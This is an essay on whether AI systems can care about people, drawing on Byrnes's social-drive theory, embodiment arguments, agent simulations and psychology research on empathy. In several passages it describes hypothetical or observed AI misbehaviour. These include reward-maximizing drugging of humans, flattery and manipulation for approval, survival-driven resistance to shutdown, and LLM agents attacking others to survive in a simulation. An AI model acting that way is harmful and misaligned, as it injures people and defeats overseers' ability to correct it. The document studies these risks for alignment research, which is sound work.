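In the comments on *Social drives 1*, a reader asked why a soldier might feel compassion for a wounded enemy, or an athlete admire a rival she dislikes. Byrnes answered that the friend-or-enemy setting can flip within a second or two, depending on which aspect of a person you attend to. The reader replied that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went. Byrnes acknowledged the danger and said he could explain most psychological experiments equally well whichever way they came out. For example, if people with stage fright looked more at the audience's eyes, he could say the eyes might be causing the fright, and if they looked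 less, he could say they might be avoiding the eyes. Everyday examples that fit such a flexible theory give it little support. The broader claim that people have some innate social rewards requires much less than this specific circuit, and studies of infants, twins and patients bear on it more directly.

### Why sympathy is not enough

A developer who accepted the theory might try to give an AI only Sympathy Reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that this would produce "ruthless bliss-maxxing". The reward depends on how people seem to feel, so a powerful system that pursued nothing else could maximize it by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin drips. It might also replace humanity with some form of matter that felt more pleasure.

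People already feel a mild pull in this direction, since sympathy gives them some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to interrupt someone who finds meaning in a struggle. Sympathy Reward tracks only the part of another person's welfare that she feels, and it doesn't track her values. It would count against the kidney donor's operation because the operation would hurt.

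Byrnes thinks Approval Reward holds people back. It starts as a desire for real people to think well of them, then extends to imagined people. Someone who pictures what a friend would think of the drugged drink feels ashamed, even though the friend will never know. Over time, people learn to take pride in being honest and respecting others' wishes, and they act on this pride even when they are alone. Approval Reward therefore gives people reasons to care about how they treat others, as well as how others end up feeling.

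Whether the two would balance in an AI is less clear. Suppose it scores each plan by

λS + A

where S is the pleasure the plan would bring, A is how proud the system would be of carrying it out, and λ is the strength of sympathy. If λ is enormous, pride makes no difference, and if λ is almost zero, neither does sympathy. Byrnes infers that some setting in between lets sympathy do something important without crushing everything else. He concedes that nobody knows the setting and that the argument isn't airtight.

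The argument has a gap if shame has a limit and pleasure does not. Suppose λ, the weight on pleasure, is 0.1, and the system loses 10 points of pride for drugging people against their will. It will then drug them whenever that adds more than 100 points of pleasure, and a more capable system will find more ways to add that much. To prevent this, pride would have to act more like a prohibition, or the loss of pride would have to grow with the size of the wrong. Byrnes also worries that a system could follow every social norm while slowly shifting the norms towards bliss. His hopeful reply is that a system with foresight that was proud of treating people well would notice what it was doing and object.

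A desire for approval can also go wrong on its own. An AI that wanted admiration might flatter people, and a very powerful one might alter their brains to make them adore it. Byrnes answers that pride does not always involve a plan to win actual approval. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, without trying to manipulate either into admiring them. But he doubts that rewarding an AI with a person's approval would reliably produce this kind of pride, because seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest.

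Byrnes sees more promise in pride that grows out of something the system already enjoys. A person who loves wine, for example, may become proud of knowing a lot about it. Similarly, an AI that enjoyed resolving its own confusion might become proud of explaining things truthfully. He admits this is a strange and roundabout way to make an AI honest.

### Errors about who counts

Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to a person's suffering, and any term in the formula can be the cause. If an observer never thinks about the victim, or sees him as an automaton, p is 0. If she regards him as an enemy, k is negative, and if she regards him as unimportant, a is small. She may also get f wrong by believing that he is doing well when he isn't. Byrnes's examples of these errors include people's indifference to the suffering of slaves.

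People also have a motive to make these mistakes. Joe's misery is unpleasant for Ruth, and she could end that feeling by comforting him, leaving the café or deciding that he brought it on himself. This is the personal distress that makes an overwhelmed nurse walk out of a patient's room. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever stay. He suggests that they like to think of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety keeps drawing their attention back, and that love and other drives also play a part. If so, Sympathy Reward explains why suffering matters to people but doesn't fully explain why they try to relieve it.

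The opposite error is to feel sympathy for something that has no welfare. Byrnes gives a silly example, concern for teddy bears, and a serious one, Blake Lemoine, an engineer who tried to help Google's chatbot LaMDA. Concern for insects is an error only if they can't suffer, and Byrnes takes no position on whether they can. The range of things a person sympathizes with can also change. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to worry about them after reading an essay or seeing her friends start to worry.

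An AI with copied social drives might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it might give teddy bears resources that people need. Byrnes would build in detectors for human faces and speech, which developers already know how to make. He is inclined to have the AI care about people but not animals, and to rely on people's concern for animals to protect them. Animals would then get only as much protection as people wanted for them, which has often been very little.

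### Culture or drives

The main challenge to Byrnes came from a reader in the discussion under his *Perils* essay, who argued that people learn much of their morality from culture, through the same predictive process that builds the rest of their world model. Nobody is born with the idea that every being's suffering counts equally, and hardly anyone held it before the eighteenth century. For most of history, people with the same innate drives lived beside slaves and saw nothing wrong with slavery. Some people are now moved by the idea because they encountered it often enough for it to shape their feelings.

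The reader offered language models as further evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus can reason carefully about moral situations quite unlike those in its training. Its intuitions probably come from similar cases in its pretraining text, human discussions of morality, and later training on Anthropic's written principles. The reader would rather have a being with Claude Opus's morality rule the world than a randomly chosen person.

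Byrnes replied that language models absorb culture by learning to predict text, whereas people absorb it because their innate drives make them want to. People also adopt the habits of those they admire much more readily than other people's. Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, likewise argues that approval and disapproval act as rewards and punishments in passing on norms. Byrnes added that even concern for all beings draws on compassion, which is innate. He said that other movements draw on drives such as spite, curiosity or a sense of justice, and that no movement campaigns for a goal that no such drive supports, such as trees having an even number of leaves.

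The example of the leaves is a good reason to think that culture needs something in people to work on. But slavery shows that drives alone determine little about people's moral views, since people with much the same drives have both kept slaves and campaigned to free them. Byrnes accepts that where people end up is complicated and that their nature may not determine it. If drives supply the motivation behind human morality and culture supplies much of its direction, human text should be a good source of that direction, but a language model would have to get the motivation from its training.

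Byrnes conceded to the same reader that today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they learn to imitate people. In *6 reasons*, he says that they show some of the behaviour typical of Approval Reward because they imitate people who have it. Pessimists call this behaviour fake or fragile, and he does not say whether they are right. He did not expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence. His warning is mainly about systems trained chiefly by reinforcement learning, which he expects to lack Approval Reward unless programmers put it in.

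## The objection that care needs a body, feelings and relationships

Byrnes traces human care to rewards that genes build into the brain. Other researchers trace it further back, to the vulnerable body that the brain has to keep alive. They think a system that can't be hurt, feels nothing and depends on nobody lacks something care requires, no matter how much text about people it was trained on.

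### Three claims about the body

The claim that care depends on the body may mean only that the body explains how humans came to care. Edge's *Caring Machines* suggests that caring began in the ancient brain circuits that keep parents looking after their young instead of eating or abandoning them. Dolphins have this capacity and often protect human swimmers, whereas sharks have feelings but can't empathize. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) similarly holds that the bond between mammal mothers and their offspring gradually extended to mates, kin and groups. Comparisons between species could support this history, but it wouldn't show that an AI can't care, just as a calculator doesn't need fingers even though people probably first counted on theirs.

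A stronger claim is that any caring agent needs a mechanism that the body supplies, such as the constant work of staying alive. Researchers can test this by building agents with and without the mechanism, and a single caring agent without it would refute the claim. If the claim is true, it gives a reason to doubt that today's language models can care, but it doesn't rule out care in a machine with needs of its own.

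Finally, someone may mean that feeling is part of care, so something without feelings could not care, however it behaved. Experiments on behaviour cannot settle this claim. Settling it requires an argument about what care is, and then a theory of which things can feel.

### Something at stake

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but leave open whose goals they are. A chess program's goal comes from its programmers, and the program is no worse off when it loses. A living thing has its own goal of staying alive. It pursues this through homeostasis, keeping internal conditions such as temperature and energy within the range it needs to survive. In creatures with minds, feelings such as hunger reflect how well this is going. Science News' *A will to survive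 might take AI to the next level* contrasts this with a robot whose owners keep its wires connected and its current steady. Such a robot doesn't need feelings because it never has to look after itself.

The two neuroscientists would therefore build robots from soft materials full of sensors. A cut in the skin would threaten the parts inside, and the robot would have to detect and repair the cut. They expect such a machine to discover basic goals and values for itself.

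This gives the robot a reason to value its own survival, but not yet a reason to value anyone else's. Man and Damasio accept this, since they propose two rules for robots: feel good, and feel empathy. Science News reports that they rely on an "obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and other people's to make it behave well. Care would come from that link, which doesn't follow from the robot's need to survive.

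A goal can probably also be an agent's own without coming from a drive to survive. A mother may want her child to live more than she wants to live herself. On the standard account of altruism, it doesn't matter where that desire came from.

### From staying alive to helping others

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues (2025) try to derive concern for others from an agent's own survival. They propose two conditions, named with terms from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent is part of its environment, so events can change its sensors, its limbs or the process by which it makes choices. "Being-towards-death" means that the agent will drift into a terminal state, where nothing it does makes any difference, unless it keeps working to prevent this. Most simulated agents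 don't face this second condition, because the program resets them when they die.

An agent that has to avoid terminal states for a long time in an unpredictable world does well to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues formalise this as a drive for empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Its usual definition is

E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's actions, S′ is the state they lead to, and I is how much an observer can learn about that state from the actions, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing among the actions. If every course of action has one certain result, E is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach. A robot that can reach eight states has three bits of empowerment. If its arm breaks and it can reach only two, it has one bit. In a terminal state it can reach only one, so it has zero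 bits.

Other agents matter because they can widen or narrow these options. Agents that cooperate can reach outcomes that none could reach alone, so each has a reason to keep the others able to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an embodied agent controls even its own body imperfectly, so there is no sharp boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The agent may come to treat whatever reliably coordinates with it as part of itself, and look after that too. They call this a "slippery slope" towards care.

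The argument from cooperation explains why an agent would help others, but not why it would care about them. Christov-Moore and colleagues call protecting others' ability to act "instrumentally valuable". The agent ultimately wants to protect its own options, so it would stop helping a partner who was no longer useful. The argument about the boundaries of the self comes closer to explaining care, since people do value parts of themselves. But it applies best to partners who are reliable and easy to coordinate with, and a woman with dementia may be neither. A person's welfare also differs from the options she has. Comforting a frightened patient the night before her operation may make her feel better while leaving her options unchanged.

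The wish to survive can also turn agents against each other. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent may gain in the short run by restricting others, but they expect this to backfire over longer periods when agents depend on one another. A system powerful enough to manage without people would have much less to lose by restricting them.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, studied this conflict by having language models control agents in a simulated world. The agents used energy at every step and died when it ran out. They could share energy or kill another agent and take its energy, and the instructions didn't tell them to survive. In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half of theirs. One attacker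 told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

All the models faced the same danger, so the danger alone can't explain why some shared and others killed. The rates are uncertain, since every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per model. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% when the instructions described the situation as a game. A supporter of embodiment could fairly object that these models were never vulnerable, because their energy was only a number in a prompt. A better test would use agents that learn from their own needs.

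### Simulated agents that share food

Yoshida and Man (2024) built such agents in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. They modelled their first simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can't reach any. Each is either well fed or hungry, and a well-fed agent has a one in ten chance of becoming hungry at each step. The Possessor can eat the food or pass it to the Partner. The run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps.

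The Possessor learns from the reward

r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

where β is a positive constant and D is its drive, which measures how far its internal state is from the ideal. It therefore earns reward when its drive falls. In some conditions, the researchers coupled the two agents by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 D_partner

They compared four conditions:

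| Condition | Possessor can observe the Partner's hunger | Partner's hunger raises the Possessor's drive | Learns to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Yes, often when the Partner isn't hungry |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly when the Partner is hungry |

Merely observing the Partner's hunger wasn't enough. A follow-up, Yoshida and Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), gives figures that help explain why. An agent's own drive is about 0.05 when it is well fed and 3.0 when it is hungry. With coupling, a well-fed Possessor lowers its drive by about 1.47 when it passes food to a hungry Partner. Passing food also carries a one in ten chance that the Possessor becomes hungry, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. Without coupling, the Possessor would face that increase with no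 offsetting reduction, so it learns to keep eating even when it is full.

The researchers found the same pattern when the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions, and again when both agents could roam an open field. In the field, an agent whose energy ran too low couldn't move until the other fed it, so each might later need the other's help. This looks like the mutual dependence from which Christov-Moore and colleagues expect care to grow, yet the agents learned to help only when the researchers added the coupling. Although Christov-Moore and colleagues cite these findings in support of their account, the field result seems to count against it.

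However, the experiment could not show what happens over long periods, because the agents gave too little weight to distant rewards. They valued a reward 1% less for every step they had to wait, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of its full value. Accidents that could disable a healthy agent happened only about once in 2,000 steps for each agent. An agent that looked further ahead might have learned to help a partner it expected to need, though its help would still have been a means to its own survival.

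### What the coupling does

The coupling puts the Partner's welfare into the Possessor's reward function, so one would expect coupled agents to help. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) obtains cooperation in much the same way. Each agent predicts its opponent's behaviour from past play, but the cooperation comes mainly from a parameter that sets how much the agent weights the opponent's welfare.

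Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tried to avoid giving the agent a separate reward for its partner's welfare. Sanyal's agent plans by scoring only its own predicted internal state, but its distress includes its partner's:

d = d_self + λ d_other

In the simplest task, the agent had one item of food, which it ate when λ was below about 0.91 and gave away when λ was higher. Giving the food away left the agent with 0.54 units of energy and its partner with 0.44, compared with 0.79 and 0.19 when the agent ate it. In a longer task, a coupled agent fetched food from one end of a corridor and carried it to a partner at the other. It stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or replaced the signal about the partner with a wrong one, although its planning was otherwise unchanged. When staying alive took more energy, the agent did not rescue its partner at any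 coupling strength Sanyal tried.

Sanyal denies that this is a social reward under another name, because the partner's state acts through how the agent regulates itself. The difference seems small, since the agent's score gets worse whether the distress is its own or its partner's. Sanyal does not claim that the agent has empathy, and acknowledges that observation alone was bound to have no effect in this design, because when λ is zero, nothing the agent knows about its partner can affect its score.

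The simulations also give little support to the claim that a caring agent needs a vulnerable body. The coupling has to outweigh the agent's own hunger. If Yoshida and Man removed the Possessor's drive from their formula, any positive weight on the Partner's drive would make the Possessor feed a hungry Partner. The agent's own needs don't make it help, though an agent may have to maintain itself to go on helping.

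Christov-Moore and colleagues cite another simulation, in which an agent gave up some of its freedom of action so that a pet could move about more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but it did this when its representation of the world included the pet's states. This was also a kind of coupling, because the pet's movements could then add to the variety of futures that the agent was maximising.

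A coupled agent may also act only to relieve its own distress, like the overwhelmed nurse who leaves the patient's room. The food-sharing agents could not escape in this way, because no action would have cut them off from their partner's hunger. Giving them that option would help show whether they were pursuing the partner's welfare or their own relief.

Yoshida and Man's follow-up comes closer to the question of what an AI can learn from data. Its agents couldn't observe each other's hunger directly, but hunger produced an outward expression by the same rule in every agent. The Possessor learned to infer its own hunger from its own expressions, then used this skill to infer the Partner's hunger from the Partner's expressions. Pairs survived for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average when the Possessor had learned this skill and could both observe the Partner and share its drive. They survived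 for about 1,100 to 1,200 steps when it hadn't learned to read expressions, and about 350 when it had learned but there was no coupling.

This way of reading others works only if both bodies show hunger in the same way, so an AI couldn't apply it directly to people. A language model can instead draw on what people have written at length about how they feel and how they show it. In the simulation, though, the agents learned only how to read each other, and the researchers supplied the motive to help.

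### Care within relationships

Another form of the objection is that care depends on relationships. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, says that many kinds of care are rooted in the relationship between a carer and a particular person. This care differs from the bargain that many theories of morality use to explain cooperation, in which people trade off their interests. A father can't bargain with his helpless baby. He extends his own interests to include the baby's and expects nothing in return. His child will also choose her own goals and may reject his, so his care has to leave room for her values as well as protect her welfare. Gopnik thinks people trying to align AI should learn from parents, teachers and other carers, and she doesn't conclude that an AI can't care.

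*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* is more sceptical. In close human relationships, each person responds to the other's needs, but the paper stipulates that current and near-future AI systems aren't sentient and so have no welfare for a user to promote. It also denies that they help users for the users' own sake. A nanny may become attached to a child and, if the family has to let her go, try to keep him from feeling abandoned, though no contract requires it. On this account, an AI can't develop such a concern. Its apparent care depends on its provider's choices and may end if the user stops paying. When the company behind the companion app Replika changed its software, the companions stopped returning users' sexual advances, and some users said the change had harmed them.

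A provider's power to change an AI is a good reason not to rely on the AI's care, but it doesn't show that the care is false while it lasts, because it doesn't determine what the AI is aiming at now. Similarly, a brain injury may end a man's love for his wife, yet he may have loved her for her own sake until then. If an AI has no welfare, nobody can care about it in the sense of wanting its life to go well, but it doesn't follow that the AI can't care about anyone else.

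Relationships, like bodies, may explain how people came to care, but care may not always require them. A person may learn to care from the people who raised her and later donate a kidney to a stranger. It is harder to say whether an AI could learn to care by reading about other people's relationships or talking to users, as children do through their relationships with the people who raise them.

### Caring without shared feeling

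Damasio still holds that caring requires consciousness. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he says that consciousness arises from feelings about the state of the body. He bases this partly on the finding that patients who had completely lost consciousness all had damage to the brainstem, which receives signals from the body. Large injuries to the cortex impaired consciousness but didn't abolish it in the same way. This evidence about the human brain doesn't show that every conscious system must work like one. Damasio thinks a vulnerable AI could develop a different kind of consciousness. He also doesn't think consciousness is enough for care, since a conscious person can be very mean.

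In the interview, he adds that someone who wasn't conscious wouldn't know whether she cared about others. But not knowing that you care is different from not caring. A mother under general anaesthetic feels nothing, yet most people would say she still cares about her son. Her care seems to consist at least partly in what she would notice, do and give up for him when she woke. Someone who thinks care requires feeling can reply that it also includes how she would feel, such as her grief if he died. The dispute is then over whether a system with all her other dispositions, but no capacity to feel, would care or only resemble someone who did.

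One reply is that a state without feeling could have the same effects as a feeling. It could draw the system's attention to someone's distress, make relieving that distress a priority, and last until the distress was over. In the master's thesis *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) argues that an AI's behaviour reflects what its network represents, whether or not the AI has experiences. Small networks in the thesis learned a game about a frog and a toad in which loss of energy stood for distress. Under some conditions, the networks came to represent their own distress and the other character's in similar ways, and one of the circuits involved influenced helping. Researchers have also found representations of emotions in language models. Such states could make an AI care, if caring means having another's welfare as an aim that guides one's actions. They wouldn't be enough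 for Helton, who holds that caring requires consciousness and passions.

Concern may also come from a principle. Someone who donates to famine relief because she thinks every life matters may feel very little for people she will never meet, and still want them to live for their own sake. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such a principle into AI, called "boundless care", an unconditional and impartial concern for the flourishing of all beings. GPT-4o did better on a safety benchmark when asked to reflect on this and three other Buddhist principles. This shows that the principles can improve a model's answers, but not that the model cares about anyone. Acting on a principle amounts to care only if the aim is people's welfare. A system that merely obeyed the principle would be more like the man who returns a book because he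 promised to.

Principled concern could have practical advantages, since an AI wouldn't get exhausted by other people's suffering as nurses and therapists can. Studies of psychopathy and of people who can't feel pain can help determine how far people can care about others without sharing their feelings.

### Building in vulnerability

If an AI did need something at stake, developers could try to provide it. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest simulated agents whose sensors get less precise as damage builds up, whose movements weaken as their energy runs low, and whose memories decay. Damasio doubts that robots are vulnerable in the way living things are. He says someone can take an axe to a robot, but it doesn't grow, age or decline as a living body does, and its switch always works the same way.

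Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might resist being shut down or corrected if it wanted to stay alive. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. They also expect an agent that has experienced irreversible losses to be careful about drastic actions. But an agent that had learned to avoid losses to itself might still inflict irreversible losses on others, unless it already cared about them.

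Even an AI that feels nothing may need electricity and computing power to pursue its goals. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* warns that these needs could conflict with those of users, and that an AI able to imitate a close relationship could exploit people's emotions to meet its own. Building in stronger needs would make this conflict worse. In the food-sharing simulations, an agent's own hunger worked against helping, and only the coupling overcame it. Developers who gave an AI a drive to survive before they knew how to make other people's welfare matter to it would add a motive that competes with care.

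## What studies of people show about where care comes from

Rival accounts of care make different predictions about people. If care depends on a certain kind of upbringing, children who never had it should tend to care less. If it depends on a certain feeling, people who have never had that feeling should lack care. Researchers have studied both groups. Psychological egoists, however, deny that anyone cares about others for their own sake, because they think people want another's good only as a means to their own.

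### An easy way out

The psychologist Daniel Batson has tested egoism for four decades. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) explain his method through an example about two colleagues, Suzie and Frank. Suzie loves music, and one morning she is unusually attentive to Frank, who has money. He can't tell whether she wants his company or a concert ticket. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she invites John. Her choice, once she could get to the concert without Frank, shows that she had wanted a ticket from him. Batson likewise looked for situations in which people could get the selfish benefits of helping without helping.

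One such benefit is relief from their own distress at seeing someone suffer. In 1981, Batson and his colleagues showed 44 students a scripted recording, presented as closed-circuit television, in which an actress playing a woman called Elaine appeared to receive electric shocks. Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to even mild shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students would have to watch eight more rounds if they refused, while others could leave. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each student a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that showed values and interests either very similar to the student's own or very different. The table gives the proportion who agreed to take the shocks.

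| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Low empathy** | 18% | 64% |
| **High empathy** | 91% | 82% |

Students with low empathy mostly helped when they would otherwise have had to watch Elaine suffer, while students with high empathy helped even when they could leave, as you would expect if they wanted her suffering to stop and not just to avoid seeing it. Each group had only eleven students, but Batson and Shaw report the same pattern in more than half a dozen experiments. When the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", an easy exit reduced helping even among students who reported a lot of empathy, so the desire to avoid pain can outweigh a real desire for Elaine's good.

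An egoist can reply that leaving the room doesn't end the observer's distress. If your mother were in agony, you would keep thinking about her after you left, so helping might be the only way to feel better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later experiment by Stocks and colleagues (2009) that varied how easily people thought they could forget the victim. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected to forget fairly easily.

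### Guilt, praise and shared joy

Batson's group tested other selfish motives in the same way.

| Possible selfish aim | What the experimenters changed | Result among people with high empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding disapproval | Nobody would know if they refused | They still helped more than people with low empathy |
| Avoiding guilt | They learned that most others had refused | They still helped at a high rate |
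| Earning praise or pride | The threat to the victim went away before they could help | Their mood still improved |
| Sharing the victim's joy | They would never hear whether their help had worked | They still helped |

In another test of guilt, people who volunteered to take shocks in a victim's place first had to pass a qualifying task. When the task was so hard that most people would fail, a person could volunteer, make little effort and fail without feeling guilty. People with low empathy did worse on the hard version than on the easy one, while people with high empathy did better, as if they were trying to qualify.

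Batson's test of whether people help in order to share the joy of those they help is relevant to the difference between wanting something and wanting evidence of it. His volunteers helped people they would never hear from. They behaved like the daughter who wants her mother to be comfortable, even if she can't see that she is.

People can also want to be the one who helps, which seems partly selfish. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, gives the example of Nate, who sees a woman trapped under a car and wants to save her himself. May classifies a desire by who must benefit for it to be satisfied. Nate can't get what he wants unless the woman benefits, so May counts his desire as altruistic even though it is partly about himself. A man who wants to steal a kiss, and doesn't mind whether the woman likes it, can get what he wants without benefiting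 her.

### How well the experiments hold up

Many of these experiments were small and old. In the original test of whether people help to avoid disapproval, from 1986, students read notes from a lonely newcomer called Janet and could offer to spend time with her. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated it with 280 undergraduates. Students who felt more empathy again offered more help. But instructions to imagine Janet's feelings did not significantly change how much students helped, and neither did keeping their offers secret. The repeat therefore found only a correlation between empathy and helping, which could reflect the kind of person who reports a lot of empathy.

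*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) combined 177 results from 85 papers. It found that telling people to stay detached lowered their concern for a victim, but telling them to imagine the victim's feelings did not significantly raise it. Many "high-empathy" groups were probably reacting normally, and the "low-empathy" groups were holding their reactions back. Instructions to empathize therefore have less effect than they seemed to, but the finding suggests that concern is many people's ordinary response to one person in trouble. Most of the people studied were college students in North America and Western Europe.

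Attempts to raise generosity by raising empathy have also had mixed results. In the dictator game, one player divides some money with another, who has no say. *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* reports that people gave away over 70% of their money after an exercise that showed them the recipient suffering. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports that a common perspective-taking exercise made no difference in another version of the game. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* covers three experiments with 1,188 people, in which manipulating empathy did not change how fast they learned to benefit someone in need.

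Some rival explanations remain untested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that believers might help in secret to avoid divine punishment, since a sealed envelope hides nothing from God. People might also help for reasons that are neither egoism nor care. They might have an ultimate desire to follow a norm, such as "help those who suffer", or they might act out of habit, with no ultimate desire involved.

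Another objection is that empathy blurs the line between self and other, so that helpers are really helping themselves. Cialdini et al. argued in 1997 that a sense of "oneness" explains helping better than empathy does. They measured oneness partly by asking people to pick, from pairs of overlapping circles, the pair that best showed their relationship with the person in need. But someone who picks circles with a large overlap probably means that she and the other person are close. She doesn't believe that they are the same person, and close friends can want each other's good.

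The experiments give good evidence against the popular versions of egoism and fair evidence that people sometimes care about others for their own sake. They can't show where that care came from, because every volunteer was an adult with a history of rewards, relationships and feelings.

### Twins and inherited differences

Twin studies can separate some of these influences. The most relevant ones concern callous-unemotional traits in children, which include low empathy, little remorse and shallow emotion. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If r_MZ and r_DZ are the correlations between identical and fraternal twins on some trait, then a rough estimate of how much genes contribute to differences between children is

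h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

The contribution of the shared home is 2r_DZ − r_MZ, and the remaining 1 − r_MZ comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including measurement error. In *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026) studied 13,486 British seven-year-olds. The correlations for these traits were 0.65 for identical twins (r_MZ) and 0.37 for fraternal twins (r_DZ), which gives 0.56 for genes, 0.09 for the shared home and 0.35 for everything else. Their fuller model gave nearly the same estimates, 0.59, 0.07 and 0.34. In an American sample of 1,196 children from poorer neighbourhoods, they attributed about half of the variation to genes and found no effect of the shared home.

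Children's callous-unemotional traits also change as they grow up. In *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020) followed 8,958 twin pairs from ages 7 to 16. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in the children's starting levels of these traits, but only 43.6% of the differences in how those levels changed. The genes that influenced the change were mostly different from those that influenced the starting levels.

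Most of this evidence comes from mothers' answers to a few questions, such as whether a child is kind to younger children, and both British results come from the same group of twins. Twin studies also assume that parents don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children* (Viding, Price and colleagues, 2013) avoided this assumption by comparing the DNA of unrelated children, and estimated heritability at close to zero. The method detects only the combined effect of common genetic variants, so rare variants or interactions between genes could explain why its estimate is lower than those from twin studies. Still, the result makes the size of the genetic contribution much less certain than the twin figures suggest.

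The twin results are evidence that children differ from birth in how readily ordinary family life leads them to care. Even high heritability would not mean that children are born caring, just as heritable differences in mathematical ability don't mean that children are born knowing mathematics. The results fit the claim that care depends partly on how the learner is built, but they don't favour Byrnes's proposed circuit over any other inherited difference.

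Upbringing can change an inherited risk. Takahashi and colleagues cite adoption studies in which children whose biological parents behaved antisocially were more likely to develop callous traits, even when they were adopted at or shortly after birth. Warm and consistent adoptive parents reduced that risk. Tomlinson and colleagues found that environmental influences were larger among more anxious children. They suggest that some children are callous mainly by temperament, while others become so partly in response to adversity. They can't identify which experiences matter, because their method groups all individual experiences together with measurement error.

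### What babies and toddlers do

If concern for others were inborn, it might show very early. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed babies a wooden shape with eyes struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies could then reach for either character, all twelve six-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds chose the helper. Many people took this as a sign that a moral sense is innate.

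A much larger study did not reproduce this result. In 2024, the ManyBabies collaboration published a replication by 37 laboratories on five continents, with usable data from 567 babies. Of the babies who watched the climber, 49.34% preferred the helper, about what chance would produce. Babies might still show a preference at a later age or with different displays. But liking a helper is different from wanting to help, so the original result would have been weak evidence of care even if it had been replicated.

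The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which children of about 18 months crossed a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult had dropped. They did this without a request or a reward, with their parents out of the room, and even when they had to stop playing with a new toy. Rewarding them seemed to make them less willing to help later, which suggests that they weren't helping for a reward.

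But an 18-month-old has already had many months of smiles and thanks. She may also enjoy finishing a task, and a person who drops a clothespin hardly suffers. In an online discussion at the National Humanities Center (2009), Batson himself agreed that much of young children's helping probably doesn't come from empathy. He said it might not be altruistic, or might be altruistic but have another source.

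A desire to help can also be both innate and learned. *The Ways of Altruism* (Piccinini and Schulz, 2018) describes an inborn disposition to want to help when, for example, a baby cries. Experience could still determine whom the disposition applies to, such as the people someone grew up with. Other desires to help come from reward, or from absorbing a society's norms. A toddler who hands an adult a dropped clothespin could be helping for any of these reasons.

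### Orphanages and cultures

Nearly all the twins had families, so the twin results don't show that family life hardly matters to whether children care about others. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers studied 136 Romanian children between about six months and two and a half years old who had spent their first months or years in institutions, where staff on rotating shifts looked after many children at once. The researchers randomly assigned half of the children to foster families, while the others received the usual care.

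Humphreys and colleagues (2015) measured callous-unemotional traits when the children were about 12. Children with a history of institutional care had more of these traits on average than children who had always lived with families. Among boys, those assigned to foster care had fewer than those assigned to the usual care, apparently because their carers responded better when the boys were upset. The researchers found no such benefit for girls.

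Because the trial assigned children to foster families at random, genes can't explain the difference between the two groups of boys. But the trial was small and the effect appeared only in boys, so it may not hold up. Foster care also improved many things at once, including stimulation and language. If the result is right, it fits with the twin studies. Differences between ordinary homes may matter little because nearly all of them provide what a child needs, while an institution may not. In that case, a child could need both a disposition to care and a responsive adult.

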